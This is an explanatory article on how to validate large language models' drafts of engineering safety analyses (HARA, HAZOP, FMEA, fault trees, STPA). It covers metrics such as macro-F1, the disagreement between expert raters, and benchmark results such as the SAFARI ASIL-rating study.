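# Validating AI-assisted safety analysis: testing its reasoning, its correctness and its links to safety requirements

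## What does AI-assisted safety analysis produce, and what has to be validated?

In safety analysis, engineers work out how a system could harm someone and decide what the design has to do about it. Carmakers, machine builders, chemical companies, reactor operators and makers of medical devices all do it, mostly while the system exists only as drawings and descriptions. The analysis produces tables of hazards, risk ratings, logic diagrams and lists of requirements. Since about 2023, engineers have been trying out large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text from a prompt, to draft these documents. The drafts usually read well, but that is only weak evidence that they are correct.

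The paperwork matters because the design follows from it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the simplest way to turn a hazard into a requirement, which is to invert it. The hazard that aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation becomes the constraint that aircraft must keep that separation. Engineers then make the constraint specific. For the hazard that an aircraft slows down too little after landing, the requirement is that it must begin to slow within a specified number of seconds of touchdown, at no less than a specified rate. Designers and testers then work to those figures.

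### Five methods of analysis

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) is an early step in the development of cars and machinery. Engineers place a malfunction in a concrete situation, describe the hazardous event that results, and rate its risk. For cars, under the standard ISO 26262, they rate severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people could still avoid the harm). These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which ranges from QM, which carries no special safety requirement, through A to D, the strictest. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,000 industrial cases, gives the example of a car that produces unwanted drive force at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. Experts gave the event the highest ratings for severity and exposure, but they assigned ASIL B because the car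 was already slowing and the driver had room to react.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a method from the process industries. A team goes through the plant part by part and applies guide words such as "no" or "more" to each, looking for departures from what the designer intended. In an example from the consultancy Primatech, the team combines "no" with "flow" for the inlet line to a vessel, then asks what could cause "no flow" and what would follow. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for the method, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), treats the guide words as triggers for the imagination of specialists from several disciplines. The worksheet records their discussion. An LLM can fill in a worksheet that looks like a team's, but no such discussion has taken place.

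Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. For each part, the analyst lists the ways it can fail, the effects and often the causes. The purpose, according to IEC's *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (2018), is to establish how things might stop performing their function so that somebody can treat the problem. In *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering*, Younus, Kabir and colleagues (2025) reproduce an FMEA row about the motor of an electric car window. In this row, the small part holding the carbon brush bends, the motor sometimes connects the wrong coils, and it turns too slowly and with too little force.

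A fault tree runs in the other direction, from one unwanted top event down through AND and OR gates to the basic failures that could produce it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) uses the loss of all on-site DC power as an example. Two diesel generators and a battery must all fail, so an AND gate joins the three failures. If the drafter used an OR gate instead, the tree would wrongly show that losing the battery alone cuts all on-site DC power.

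System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) models the system as control loops and looks for commands that would be unsafe in some context, even if nothing has broken. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, is given at all, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, lasts too long, or stops too soon. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft's automatic brake, which would be unsafe if it applied the brakes during a normal takeoff.

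These products take different forms, which affects how they can be checked. An ASIL is a single label, which a program can compare with an expert's label. HAZOP and FMEA tables are open-ended lists in free text, and two good analysts will write different rows. A fault tree is a logical formula whose events are described in words, so software can analyse the logic but cannot determine whether those events belong to the actual plant.

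### What the language model does

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on LLMs in safety engineering. FMEA was the most common subject, with 29 papers, followed by HARA with 16; fault trees and STPA had 10 each. Another 14 dealt with assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its use. The field is young, and researchers relied mainly on prompting in 38 of the papers, with no substantial outside source of knowledge. Another 26 were discussion papers without a full implementation.

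Across this work, the model drafts entries, proposes ratings, links entries to other documents, and critiques what a person or another model has written. Gangopadhyay and colleagues sketch an example for a medical infusion pump that could include all four tasks. A software change alters how the pump detects a blocked line and when it sounds the alarm. The LLM drafts a new hazardous situation, in which a late alarm leaves the patient with too little of the drug, and could also propose a severity. It links the entry to the requirement on alarm timing, an earlier FMEA row about blockages, and the test that measures alarm delay. A critique step then flags the entry as a possible duplicate of an existing hazard. A human reviewer agrees and merges the two, but notes that the timing change has added a new cause and affects the evidence from the earlier test.

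Researchers report fairly consistent problems with AI-assisted safety analysis. The review found missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries, unstated assumptions and weak proposals for reducing the risk. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with fault trees that a model writes directly from a system description: missing components, different names for the same component, and no trace from a failure back to the function it affects. Inconsistent naming matters because a pump that appears under two names looks like two pumps, so the tree may show redundancy that the plant doesn't have.

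### Why an early error is costly

Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP* that all risk management starts with determining what can happen. If nobody lists a hazard, it gets no rating and therefore no requirement, which leaves testers with nothing to test. Later stages of a project are poor at finding missing requirements, although they are good at finding designs that don't meet the written ones.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, which Leveson and Thomas describe, had this form, though no AI was involved. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected a landing. Unfolding the legs also set off false signals, which engineers expected but the software requirements left out. Although no part had broken, the software registered these signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

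Missing a hazard is usually a more serious error than including a superfluous one. A superfluous hazard takes a reviewer a few minutes or, at worst, leads the company to pay for a safeguard the product did not need. A missing hazard may have no visible effect until there is an accident. Superfluous hazards can still be a serious problem, because hundreds of them can bury the important ones. Rating errors are similarly uneven. Rating a dangerous event too high makes the company overspend, but rating it QM means that no special safety requirement follows, even though the event stays visible in the table.

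### Four things to validate

"Is the AI's analysis right?" runs together several questions that need different evidence. The crossing pedestrian helps to pull them apart.

The output consists of the hazards, ratings, gates and requirements in the draft. To validate it, an evaluator usually compares it with a reference analysis made by experts, which the evaluator treats as correct. Here, the evaluator checks whether the model also arrives at ASIL B.

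The reasoning behind the output needs its own test. A model could rate the severity of the collision one step too low and the difficulty of avoiding it one step too high, and the two mistakes would cancel and still give ASIL B. Someone who checks only the final label would count that as a success, but the same mistakes may not cancel in the next case. The test is for reasoning fidelity, which means that the steps a model states follow the prescribed method and actually lead to its answer.

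The analysis then links each hazardous event to a safety goal, the goal to requirements, and the requirements to the design and the tests. Engineers call this traceability, and they want to follow the links in both directions. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst write the related hazards in brackets after every unsafe command. They use the brackets to check the hazard list, because if an important unsafe command traces to no hazard on the list, the list is probably missing one. A link can also be wrong, as when a requirement is linked to the right hazard but would do nothing to prevent it.

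The last thing to validate is the whole workflow, including the people who use the tool. Whether a draft does harm depends partly on the reviewers, who may repair a mediocre one or stop thinking for themselves when given a good one. Gangopadhyay and colleagues have proposed, but not yet run, an experiment to test the whole workflow. It would compare plain prompting, a model that retrieves company documents, and a full process with automated critique and recorded expert review. They would measure how many of the experts' hazards each set-up finds, how many of its claims lack support in the documents, and how long the reviewers need. Listing more hazards would not be enough to count as success, which seems right because an LLM can easily produce more rows.

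Evidence about one of these objects is weak evidence about the others. Most published scores measure the output, but a manufacturer who uses an AI-assisted analysis is relying on the workflow.

Four words from engineering practice recur in this subject, and people outside it often use them interchangeably:

- Verification checks that a thing meets its written specification.
- Validation checks that it does the job people need it to do, in the conditions where they will use it.
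- Qualification, for a software tool, is the procedure by which safety standards establish enough confidence in the tool for a stated use.
- Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation conforms to a standard.

The body that writes a standard may have no part in certification. IEC, for one, leaves it to independent certification bodies.

### How to read the scores

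Most evaluations of the output report accuracy, precision, recall or F1. Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the tool agrees with the reference. It can be badly misleading in safety work because severe cases tend to be rare. Suppose experts have rated 100 hazardous events, 5 as severe and 95 as minor, and a tool then rates the same events.

| | Tool: severe | Tool: minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
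| Experts: severe | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Experts: minor | 1 | 94 | 95 |

The tool agrees with the experts on 95 of the 100 events, so its accuracy is 95%, but it misses four of the five events that could kill someone.

Precision and recall bring this out, because an evaluator works them out for one class at a time. Precision is the share of the tool's "severe" ratings that are correct: 1 of 2, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the truly severe events that the tool found: 1 of 5, or 0.20. F1 combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

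F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This gives 0.29 for the severe class and 0.97 for the minor class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the class scores, here 0.63, so each class counts equally however few cases it has. A tool that rated every event minor would also reach 95% accuracy, but its macro-F1 would be 0.49.

Wu and colleagues tested nine LLMs, each with two styles of prompt, on industrial HARA cases in which some ASIL classes are far more common than others. The set-up with the best ASIL accuracy (0.533) had a macro-F1 of only 0.247, while the one with the best macro-F1 (0.261) had an accuracy of 0.415. A buyer choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick a different model from one choosing by macro-F1.

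Macro-F1 is also limited because it doesn't measure how far off a wrong answer is or in which direction. An ASIL D event that the tool rates C counts the same as one it rates QM, so an evaluator concerned with harm has to count the dangerous mistakes separately.

Precision and recall also apply to open-ended lists. Recall is the share of the experts' hazards that the tool found, and precision is the share of the tool's hazards that are correct. Kim and colleagues propose the same measures for fault trees, where the items to match are minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event.

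All of these scores depend on the reference, and experts disagree. Two functional-safety engineers reviewed every SAFARI case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Gangopadhyay and colleagues prefer to treat expert references as baselines for review rather than as perfect truth, and to keep the disagreements on record. Reference lists of hazards can also be incomplete. If the tool finds a real hazard that the experts missed, a strict comparison counts it as an error and lowers the precision, while a hazard that both missed doesn't affect any score.

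## How do AI-generated hazard analyses fare when experts check them?

Many evaluators have no reference analysis to compare the model's draft with, so they ask specialists to judge it. The results range from about one scenario in five judged valid to nearly all judged "correct and useful". Differences between models explain some of this range, but the raters also counted different things.

### STPA, from a water heater to an aircraft brake

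Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, described three versions of a simple water heater to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3. They made the versions increasingly complicated by adding valves and feedback loops. They then asked 78 yes-or-no questions built from STPA's guide words, such as whether opening the inflow valve too early could push the outgoing water above 90°C.

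Diemert and Weber, both experienced users of STPA, rated the answers themselves, word by word. They labelled text "correct and useful" if it contained no false statement or invalid inference and either correctly determined whether the command could lead to the dangerous event or gave a credible reason. The other labels were "correct but not useful" and "incorrect". They worked separately, then met and could change their labels. Their agreement after the meeting was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

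Later papers often cite their figure of 64%, which is easy to misread. It means that 50 of the 78 answers contained at least some useful text. Errors appeared in 59% of the answers, and only 35% of all the words were correct and useful. The shares also changed a good deal with the complexity of the heater:

| Version of the heater | Questions | Correct and useful words | Correct but not useful | Incorrect |
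|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| Intermediate | 28 | 44% | 39% | 17% |
| Most complex | 44 | 28% | 36% | 36% |

Even the most complex version was far simpler than a real product, so the trend is worrying despite the 64%. Correct answers could also include false statements. ChatGPT correctly replied that opening the inflow valve early would not overheat the water, but added that the valve does not affect the temperature of the outgoing water. That is false, because the incoming water cools the tank.

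Other early results were similar. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied ChatGPT to emergency braking in cars and to electricity demand management. It found ChatGPT unreliable without human intervention, but suggested that a carefully designed collaboration between people and the model might outperform experts. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, reports that Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas (2024) tested GPT-4 and found that about half of the unsafe control actions needed expert correction.

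A talk from the same year, *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), applied a stricter test. In STPA, a hazard must name the system, an unsafe condition of that system, and the losses that could follow. The speaker uploaded the *STPA Handbook* and asked ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. None of the hazards it gave complied with the handbook. For example, it listed a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a fault in one part and so a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself.

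*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports much better figures. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the whole control diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and lists of losses and hazards, whereas Charalampidou and colleagues had given their model one control action at a time. They asked GPT-4o for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command or a hazard could arise. Annotators familiar with STPA applied Diemert and Weber's three labels to whole entries. They judged 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the loss scenarios (98%) correct and useful.

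The 98% figure is doubtful because 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards from other systems, and the annotators marked all 22 correct and useful. The hazards in the prompt came from a handbook chapter that also uses examples such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant. One scenario describes a satellite that cannot collect scientific data because of a communication error, which does not help someone designing aircraft brakes. Although STPA does allow scenarios that link to a hazard without an unsafe command, as Raeisdanaei and colleagues reply, their own definition of an incorrect scenario includes one that does not pertain to the system. If those 22 are not counted as correct and useful, the total falls from 49 to 27 of 50, or 54%. The handbook is also public, so its examples may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

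Entries that are sensible individually may not form an analysis, and experts who judge them one at a time can miss this. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out an STPA and a Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) study without help. FRAM looks at how ordinary variation in everyday tasks can combine into an accident. ChatGPT was generally more comprehensive and kept closer to the requested format, but neither model's analysis covered the system as a whole or built on its earlier outputs. This is serious in STPA because analysts derive hazards from losses, unsafe control actions from hazards, and scenarios from both.

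### HAZOP worksheets that resemble the experts' own

The widest gap between two scores for the same drafts comes from a HAZOP study, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. Each model produced worksheets dozens of pages long from one standard prompt, and the researchers compared these with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% on F1 for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were "semantically valid", depending on the model.

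"Semantically valid" most naturally means that the stated cause could really produce the deviation in this plant and that the stated consequence could follow. Similarity to the experts' wording is a poor guide to whether a scenario is valid. For example, experts might write that a valve on a vessel's outlet line fails closed and the level in the vessel rises. If a model writes that the valve fails open and the level rises, nearly every word matches, but the scenario is wrong because opening the outlet valve would tend to lower the level.

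Gemini wrote the most scenarios, 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the best validity rate of any model, 0.37, fewer than 13 of these would be valid, and a reviewer would have to find and reject the other 21 or so. Most of the safeguards were also procedural. A procedure relies on an operator noticing the problem and acting in time, whereas a relief valve opens by itself, so a worksheet full of procedures can make a plant look better protected than it is. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed it, so current models could exceed 0.37, but the lesson about similarity scores does not depend on the model.

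Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used more elaborate prompting to analyse a portable water-production system. They broke the work into steps, supplied worked examples and asked the model to reason in stages. Experts on the system then reviewed the drafts for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. The study's qualitative conclusion was that the tools can help with parts of the assessment but still need to be used with caution for others. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in the Development of Safety Concepts*, reached a similar view after comparing LLM drafts of hazard analyses, safety goals and requirements with the work of experienced engineers.

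Generating draft hazard analyses is much easier than checking them. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. If a reviewer needed three minutes for each row, checking them would take ten hours. The study relied on qualitative expert assessment because few industrial reference worksheets are available.

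### FMEA from drawings and documents

Scores for FMEA tend to be higher, partly because researchers have scored narrower tasks. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) had general-purpose LLMs read architecture diagrams of several automotive systems and fill in the whole FMEA form. They compared the results with expert-validated answers, drawing on more than 12 years of functional-safety experience. Accuracy was 92% for extracting signals and classifying components, and between 70% and 90% for scoring severity, occurrence and detectability.

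The 92% shows that the models could read the drawings, but it is little evidence that they listed the right failure modes. Badly drawn diagrams markedly reduced output quality, and the models could not reliably suggest new ways to detect a failure. The lower accuracy on the scores fits a finding by Collier and colleagues (2025), which Siddique cites, that LLMs do adequately at thinking up hazards but struggle to assess risk numerically.

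*From Documents to Database* (2025) narrows the task further, to listing the places in a piece of equipment where something can fail. For 12 types of equipment, software compared the model's list with FMEAs written by experts, counting terms as a match if they were similar enough. With the entire guide document in the prompt, precision was 99% and recall 84%. That is a good result, but later columns of an FMEA build on the location, so if the tool misses one, the analysis will probably also omit the failure modes that belong there.

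Unlike a comparison with a reference analysis, expert raters can give credit for a good entry that the reference lacks. Younus and colleagues describe work by Xu (2025) in which ChatGPT named failure modes that human analysts had missed. Xu's case studies included electric scooters and car seats.

### Useful, valid and complete

Fulford and colleagues were right to separate usefulness, accuracy and coverage, because the same draft can score very differently on each. Suppose a tool writes 40 rows for a plant in which experts know of 20 hazards. Every row gives a reviewer something to think about, but only 12 describe events that could happen. Some of those 12 repeat each other, so together they cover 8 of the known hazards. The draft then scores 100% for usefulness, 30% for accuracy and 40% for coverage.

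Usefulness depends on the reader as well as the text. Diemert and Weber found that even ChatGPT's wrong explanations made them think critically and sometimes led them to new insights, so they suspect that their figures understate the benefit. They also found true statements that did not help, such as general advice to monitor the water temperature. Like the wrong explanations, the satellite's thermal malfunction could still help a specialist, who could turn it into a proper STPA hazard, but a beginner might copy it into the table unchanged.

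A rater has to know the system to judge validity, because a scenario that is possible in one plant may be impossible in another. Raters described as "familiar with STPA" can tell whether an entry has the right form, but they may not know how aircraft brakes fail.

Raters cannot tell whether a hazard list is complete by reading only the entries on it. Even a tool with good overall coverage might miss nearly all the hazards in one category. *From hallucinations to hazards* (Dokas, 2026) benchmarked LLMs on hazard analysis, and according to Siddique, the results varied significantly between categories of hazard.

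Some tools report a kind of completeness that is easier to achieve. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA tool whose program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, which an AI model then fills. When the tool analysed itself, it filled all 156 slots and linked every one to a hazard and a safety constraint. This method usefully keeps the analyst from overlooking a combination, but it cannot reveal a controller missing from the diagram or a poor answer in a slot. The tool marked none of the 156 as "not applicable", which might mean that the model reports a danger whenever it is prompted for one.

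### Does safety analysis resist benchmarking?

Siddique argues that better studies will not remove these difficulties. Nobody can check a hazard analysis by running it, as they can with code. Siddique gives three reasons why safety competence is hard to benchmark: correctness depends on context, nobody can verify completeness in advance, and experts legitimately disagree. Siddique presents all three as permanent features of the field, but they differ a lot in how much benchmarking they rule out.

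Context is the easiest problem to deal with. Siddique's example is a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised assembly cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of an elderly person with dementia who may not respond to a warning. Each rating is correct for its setting, so a test question about severity has to specify the setting. An evaluator can ask about the three settings separately, and a model that gave the same rating each time would show that it had not accounted for context. Wu and colleagues already build their benchmark from real industrial cases that specify the situation.

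Such a test doesn't measure whether the model would detect that important context was missing. Real project documents are full of unstated assumptions. Diemert and Weber deliberately left some out of their description of the heater to see how ChatGPT would respond, and a benchmark could score whether a model's output includes questions about the missing facts. So this objection is a reason to use a better-specified task, and perhaps to add a second task about underspecified systems.

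Disagreement between experts takes more work to handle, but evaluators can deal with much of it by using several reference analyses. Siddique writes that five experienced engineers will draw five different fault trees for the same system. Some of these trees may differ only in form, since two trees can divide up a system differently and still imply the same dangerous combinations of failures. Where the engineers differ in substance, a scorer could require the AI's analysis to include the hazards that every team listed, and accept any other hazard that at least one qualified team listed.

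The evaluator should also score one expert team against another. If two teams share only 60% of their hazards, a tool that shares 60% with either team is doing about as well as another expert team would. The rating studies lack a comparable human baseline. Diemert and Weber rated only ChatGPT's text, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues had annotators rate only GPT-4o's, so it is unclear how the same raters would have scored entries written by experienced analysts.

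*ICAT* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that predict physical risks around robots, offers some evidence from a neighbouring field on how much experts disagree. Three certified safety experts checked 300 cases from homes, laboratories and factories against the source documents. A majority accepted the stated severity in 88% of the cases, and 83.7% of the cases passed on all three of the benchmark's criteria. Experts can apparently agree quite well when the context is written down. However, they were approving answers that somebody else had written, which is easier than producing the same answers independently. Diemert and Weber's kappa of 0.89 has a similar weakness, because they measured it after discussing their differences.

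The objection about completeness is much harder to answer. Siddique points out that new failure modes often come to light only through incidents, sometimes years after the design is final, and that companies keep their incident records private. No benchmark can therefore prove that the analysis of a new system is complete. I think we have to accept this objection fully, though it applies equally to an analysis written entirely by people.

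A benchmark can still show that a tool's analysis is incomplete if the tool misses even one hazard that experts already know about. Siddique also calls for benchmarks of what engineers and AI find together, and these would need a list of known hazards too.

Even leading experts leave gaps in such lists. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o to link losses to hazards in the handbook's examples. For a radiation-therapy system, half of the links it proposed were not in the handbook, but some of those were plainly right. The handbook lists unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to radiation as a hazard and injury to a non-patient as a loss, but does not link the two.

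Comparing the hazard lists of two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If it has found 60% of all the hazards, there are about 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so both teams missed about four. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the teams are independent, but teams with the same training tend to overlook the same hazards, which makes the estimate too low.

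Generated hazards can also be checked against past incidents. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) measures how closely generated scenarios resemble events in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary reporting scheme. The scheme mostly captures events that somebody noticed and survived, so it contains few catastrophes. A plausible accident that has never happened also scores badly, and the paper suggests using expert ratings to catch such cases.

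The remaining option is to narrow the task until the full answer is known. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) does this for STPA by asking a model to find all the key elements in one document. An evaluator can then measure completeness, but only relative to that document. Diemert and Weber similarly ended their description of the water heater with the sentence "There are no more dangerous events". In trials without that sentence, ChatGPT had suggested other dangers, such as the water freezing in the tank. The sentence made the answers easier to score, but it also stopped the model from suggesting hazards that the analysts had not listed.

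## How well do models rate risk on real industrial cases?

A risk rating is easier to score than a list of hazards, and for many products an engineer has already assigned a rating to compare it with. Wu and colleagues made this comparison on a large scale with SAFARI, published in September 2026. Its 3,000 cases come from companies' anonymized HARA records and all concern one malfunction, in which a car produces unrequested drive force or torque.

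SAFARI has two tasks. In one, the model gets a driving situation and describes in free text the hazardous event that the malfunction could cause. In the other, it rates the event's severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the ASIL. Wu and colleagues ran nine LLMs with two prompts each, for a total of 18 set-ups. The few-shot prompt includes solved cases to imitate, and the chain-of-thought prompt includes an instruction to write out the reasoning before answering.

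### How three ratings fix the ASIL

ISO 26262 grades severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2020), published an analysis that applies these ratings to the accelerator control of an electric car. For example, it rated driving at 100 to 130 km/h in heavy traffic as E4 because a car spends more than 10% of its operating time in those conditions.

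Once an engineer has chosen the three classes, there is nothing left to judge. The standard supplies a lookup table, and this is the part for S3:

| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| C3 | A | B | C | D |

Each step down in severity lowers every entry in the table by one level, so adding the three class numbers gives the rating. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. However, if any class is zero, the event is QM whatever the other two are.

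For the pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 metres ahead, the experts chose S3, E4 and C1, which add up to 8, or ASIL B. One model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but chose C3, which raised the total to 10, or ASIL D. Wu and colleagues inspected the answer and concluded that the model had focused on how bad the collision would be and overlooked the driver's chance to avoid it.

Controllability is hard to judge even when the numbers are known, as a rough calculation shows. At 40 km/h a car covers about 11 metres per second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, stops in about 25 metres, well short of the pedestrian. If the faulty motor accelerates the car at 2 m/s² until the driver brakes, the stopping distance grows to about 33 metres, the full distance to the pedestrian. A wet road or a steep descent would increase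 it further. The experts' C1 is still defensible because the car in their case was already slowing down, but a moderate change in the unwanted force or the road could justify C2 or C3.

NHTSA's ratings showed the same sensitivity. For uncontrolled propulsion at high speed in heavy traffic, it rated controllability as C3 for a car with rear-wheel drive and C2 for one with front-wheel drive. That difference changed the rating from ASIL D to ASIL C.

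### The scores, and a simple rule that often beats them

GPT-5.5 with the few-shot prompt had the best macro-F1 for the ASIL of the 18 set-ups, 0.261. That is low, just above the limit of 0.25 for a program that gives every case the same label. The labels in SAFARI run from QM to C, so such a program would score zero on three of the four classes, and its macro-F1 over those classes could not exceed 0.25. It would come near that limit only if almost every case had the label it gave.

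A different set-up had the best accuracy, 0.533, against 0.415 for GPT-5.5. Accuracy and macro-F1 rank the set-ups differently because some classes are much more common than others. Macro-F1 gives every class the same weight, so two more correct answers in a class of 5 cases, which raise its recall by 40 points, can improve the score more than six more in a class of 60, which raise its recall by only 10.

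Wu and colleagues also wrote a set of simple rules that use no AI. The rules look at a few fields of the scenario:

- Severity is S3 if a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. Otherwise it depends on the difference in speed between the two vehicles, with S3 from 30 km/h upwards.
- Exposure is E4 on urban roads and highways and E3 in car parks, one step lower in bad weather or poor visibility.
- Controllability is C2 if nobody is driving or the other road user is within a set safe distance. In all other cases it is C0.

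These rules are crude, and an engineer would not sign off a car with them. They still did better than many of the LLM set-ups:

| Rating | Macro-F1 of the rules | Best LLM macro-F1 | LLM set-ups the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 (GPT-5.5) | 12 of 18 |
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 (Qwen3.5-397B) | 0 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 (GPT-5.5) | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 (GPT-5.5) | 5 of 18 |

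The controllability result is the most damaging, because the rules beat 13 of the 18 set-ups even though they can never assign C1 or C3 and so score zero on both classes. They can get the crossing pedestrian right only by luck. In clear weather they give S3 and E4, and then either C2, which leads to ASIL C, or C0, which leads to QM. In bad weather they could reach the correct rating, ASIL B, but through E3 and C2, which both differ from the experts' classes.

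GPT-5.5's macro-F1 of 0.514 on severity is weak evidence that it understands injuries, because rules that only check for a pedestrian and subtract two speeds achieve most of that score. The LLMs clearly added something on exposure, where every one of them beat the rules.

The models did worst on controllability, the rating with the least public data. NHTSA noted that US crash databases can support estimates of severity and that recordings of ordinary driving could provide figures for exposure, but it found no public statistics for controllability. It also found that, without objective data, safety analysts could assign different ASILs to the same hazard. It reported that this had happened for two of its seven hazards, insufficient propulsion and insufficient deceleration.

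Part of the models' low score may come from the reference labels. The 90% agreement between SAFARI's two reviewers is an average over all annotations, so their agreement on controllability could be lower. Engineers can also agree because they share a convention, such as how alert they assume a typical driver is. A competent outsider who used another convention would then score lower. The most useful additional figure would be the macro-F1 of qualified engineers from another company who rate the same cases without seeing the labels. If they scored 0.8, the models' 0.261 would show a serious lack of skill, but if they scored only 0.4, it would reflect differences in how companies rate controllability as much as the models' ability.

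### Which mistakes could hurt someone

The model that raised an ASIL B rating to D made an expensive mistake, but ratings that are too low are dangerous. The worst of these in SAFARI is a QM rating for an event that the experts rated A, B or C.

With the few-shot prompt, the models wrongly rated 14.9% of those events as QM, which means needing no special safety measures. With the chain-of-thought prompt, they did so for 41.0%. Among events that the experts rated ASIL C, the highest level in SAFARI, the share wrongly rated QM rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

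The severity, exposure and controllability classes of an ASIL C event add up to 9, and a sum of 6 or less gives QM. To rate such an event QM, a model has to underrate it by three steps in total or set one of the classes to zero. Small slips in a single class can't easily explain a rate of 39%. It seems more likely that the models often chose C0 or rated several classes one step too low. Counting the zeros in the individual answers would help check this.

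The chain-of-thought prompt may have done worse partly because it lacked solved cases, which show a model how this industry rates such events, for instance that a car 33 metres from a pedestrian can still be C1. A cleaner experiment would give both prompts the same solved cases and change only the request for reasoning. For a company choosing between the two prompts as they stand, though, the one with solved cases is the better choice. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only with estimating the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can last before it leads to harm if nothing intervenes.

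ISO 26262 requires a hazard to take the most severe ASIL among all its driving situations, so an error in one situation may not change the hazard's rating. NHTSA assessed its hazards over 69 situations and kept the worst result for each hazard. Suppose three situations put a hazard at ASIL C and the rest are QM. If a model underrates one of the three, the hazard is still rated C because of the other two. If errors were independent, a model with the few-shot error rate would rate all three as QM about once in 800 times, and a model with the chain-of-thought error rate would do so about once in 17.

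That protection is limited because a model's errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that rates every situation as controllable if the driver is attentive will underrate all three. There is no such protection against overrating, because a single situation wrongly rated D raises the whole hazard to D. A tool with scattered errors in both directions would therefore tend to produce safety goals that are too strict, while one with a consistent bias towards QM could leave a hazard with no safety goal. SAFARI's case-by-case scores do not show which of these error patterns a tool has. An evaluator could find out by grouping the cases by hazard and comparing the tool's highest rating in each group with the experts' highest.

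Tools that propose these ratings already exist. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, describes an assistant called AS-PHALT that supports engineers in a first assessment of severity, exposure, probability of occurrence and the chance of avoiding the harm. Its designers keep an engineer in charge at set checkpoints. SAFARI suggests that such an engineer should look hardest at the controllability rating and at every event the tool has marked QM.

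### An LLM as the examiner

Wu and colleagues used another LLM to score the free-text descriptions, a method known as LLM-as-a-judge. Matching labels does not work for this task because two good descriptions of the same event can differ in nearly every word. Given the experts' reference, the judge scores the model's description on four dimensions. Its scores correlated highly with those of engineers on 180 outputs.

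*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which sets out a protocol for LLM judges, recommends giving the judge a reference so that it can check an answer against the facts of the case and rely less on its own knowledge. This is a sensible precaution because, without a reference, a judge might give high scores to any answer that sounds plausible, and the models in SAFARI were good at producing such answers.

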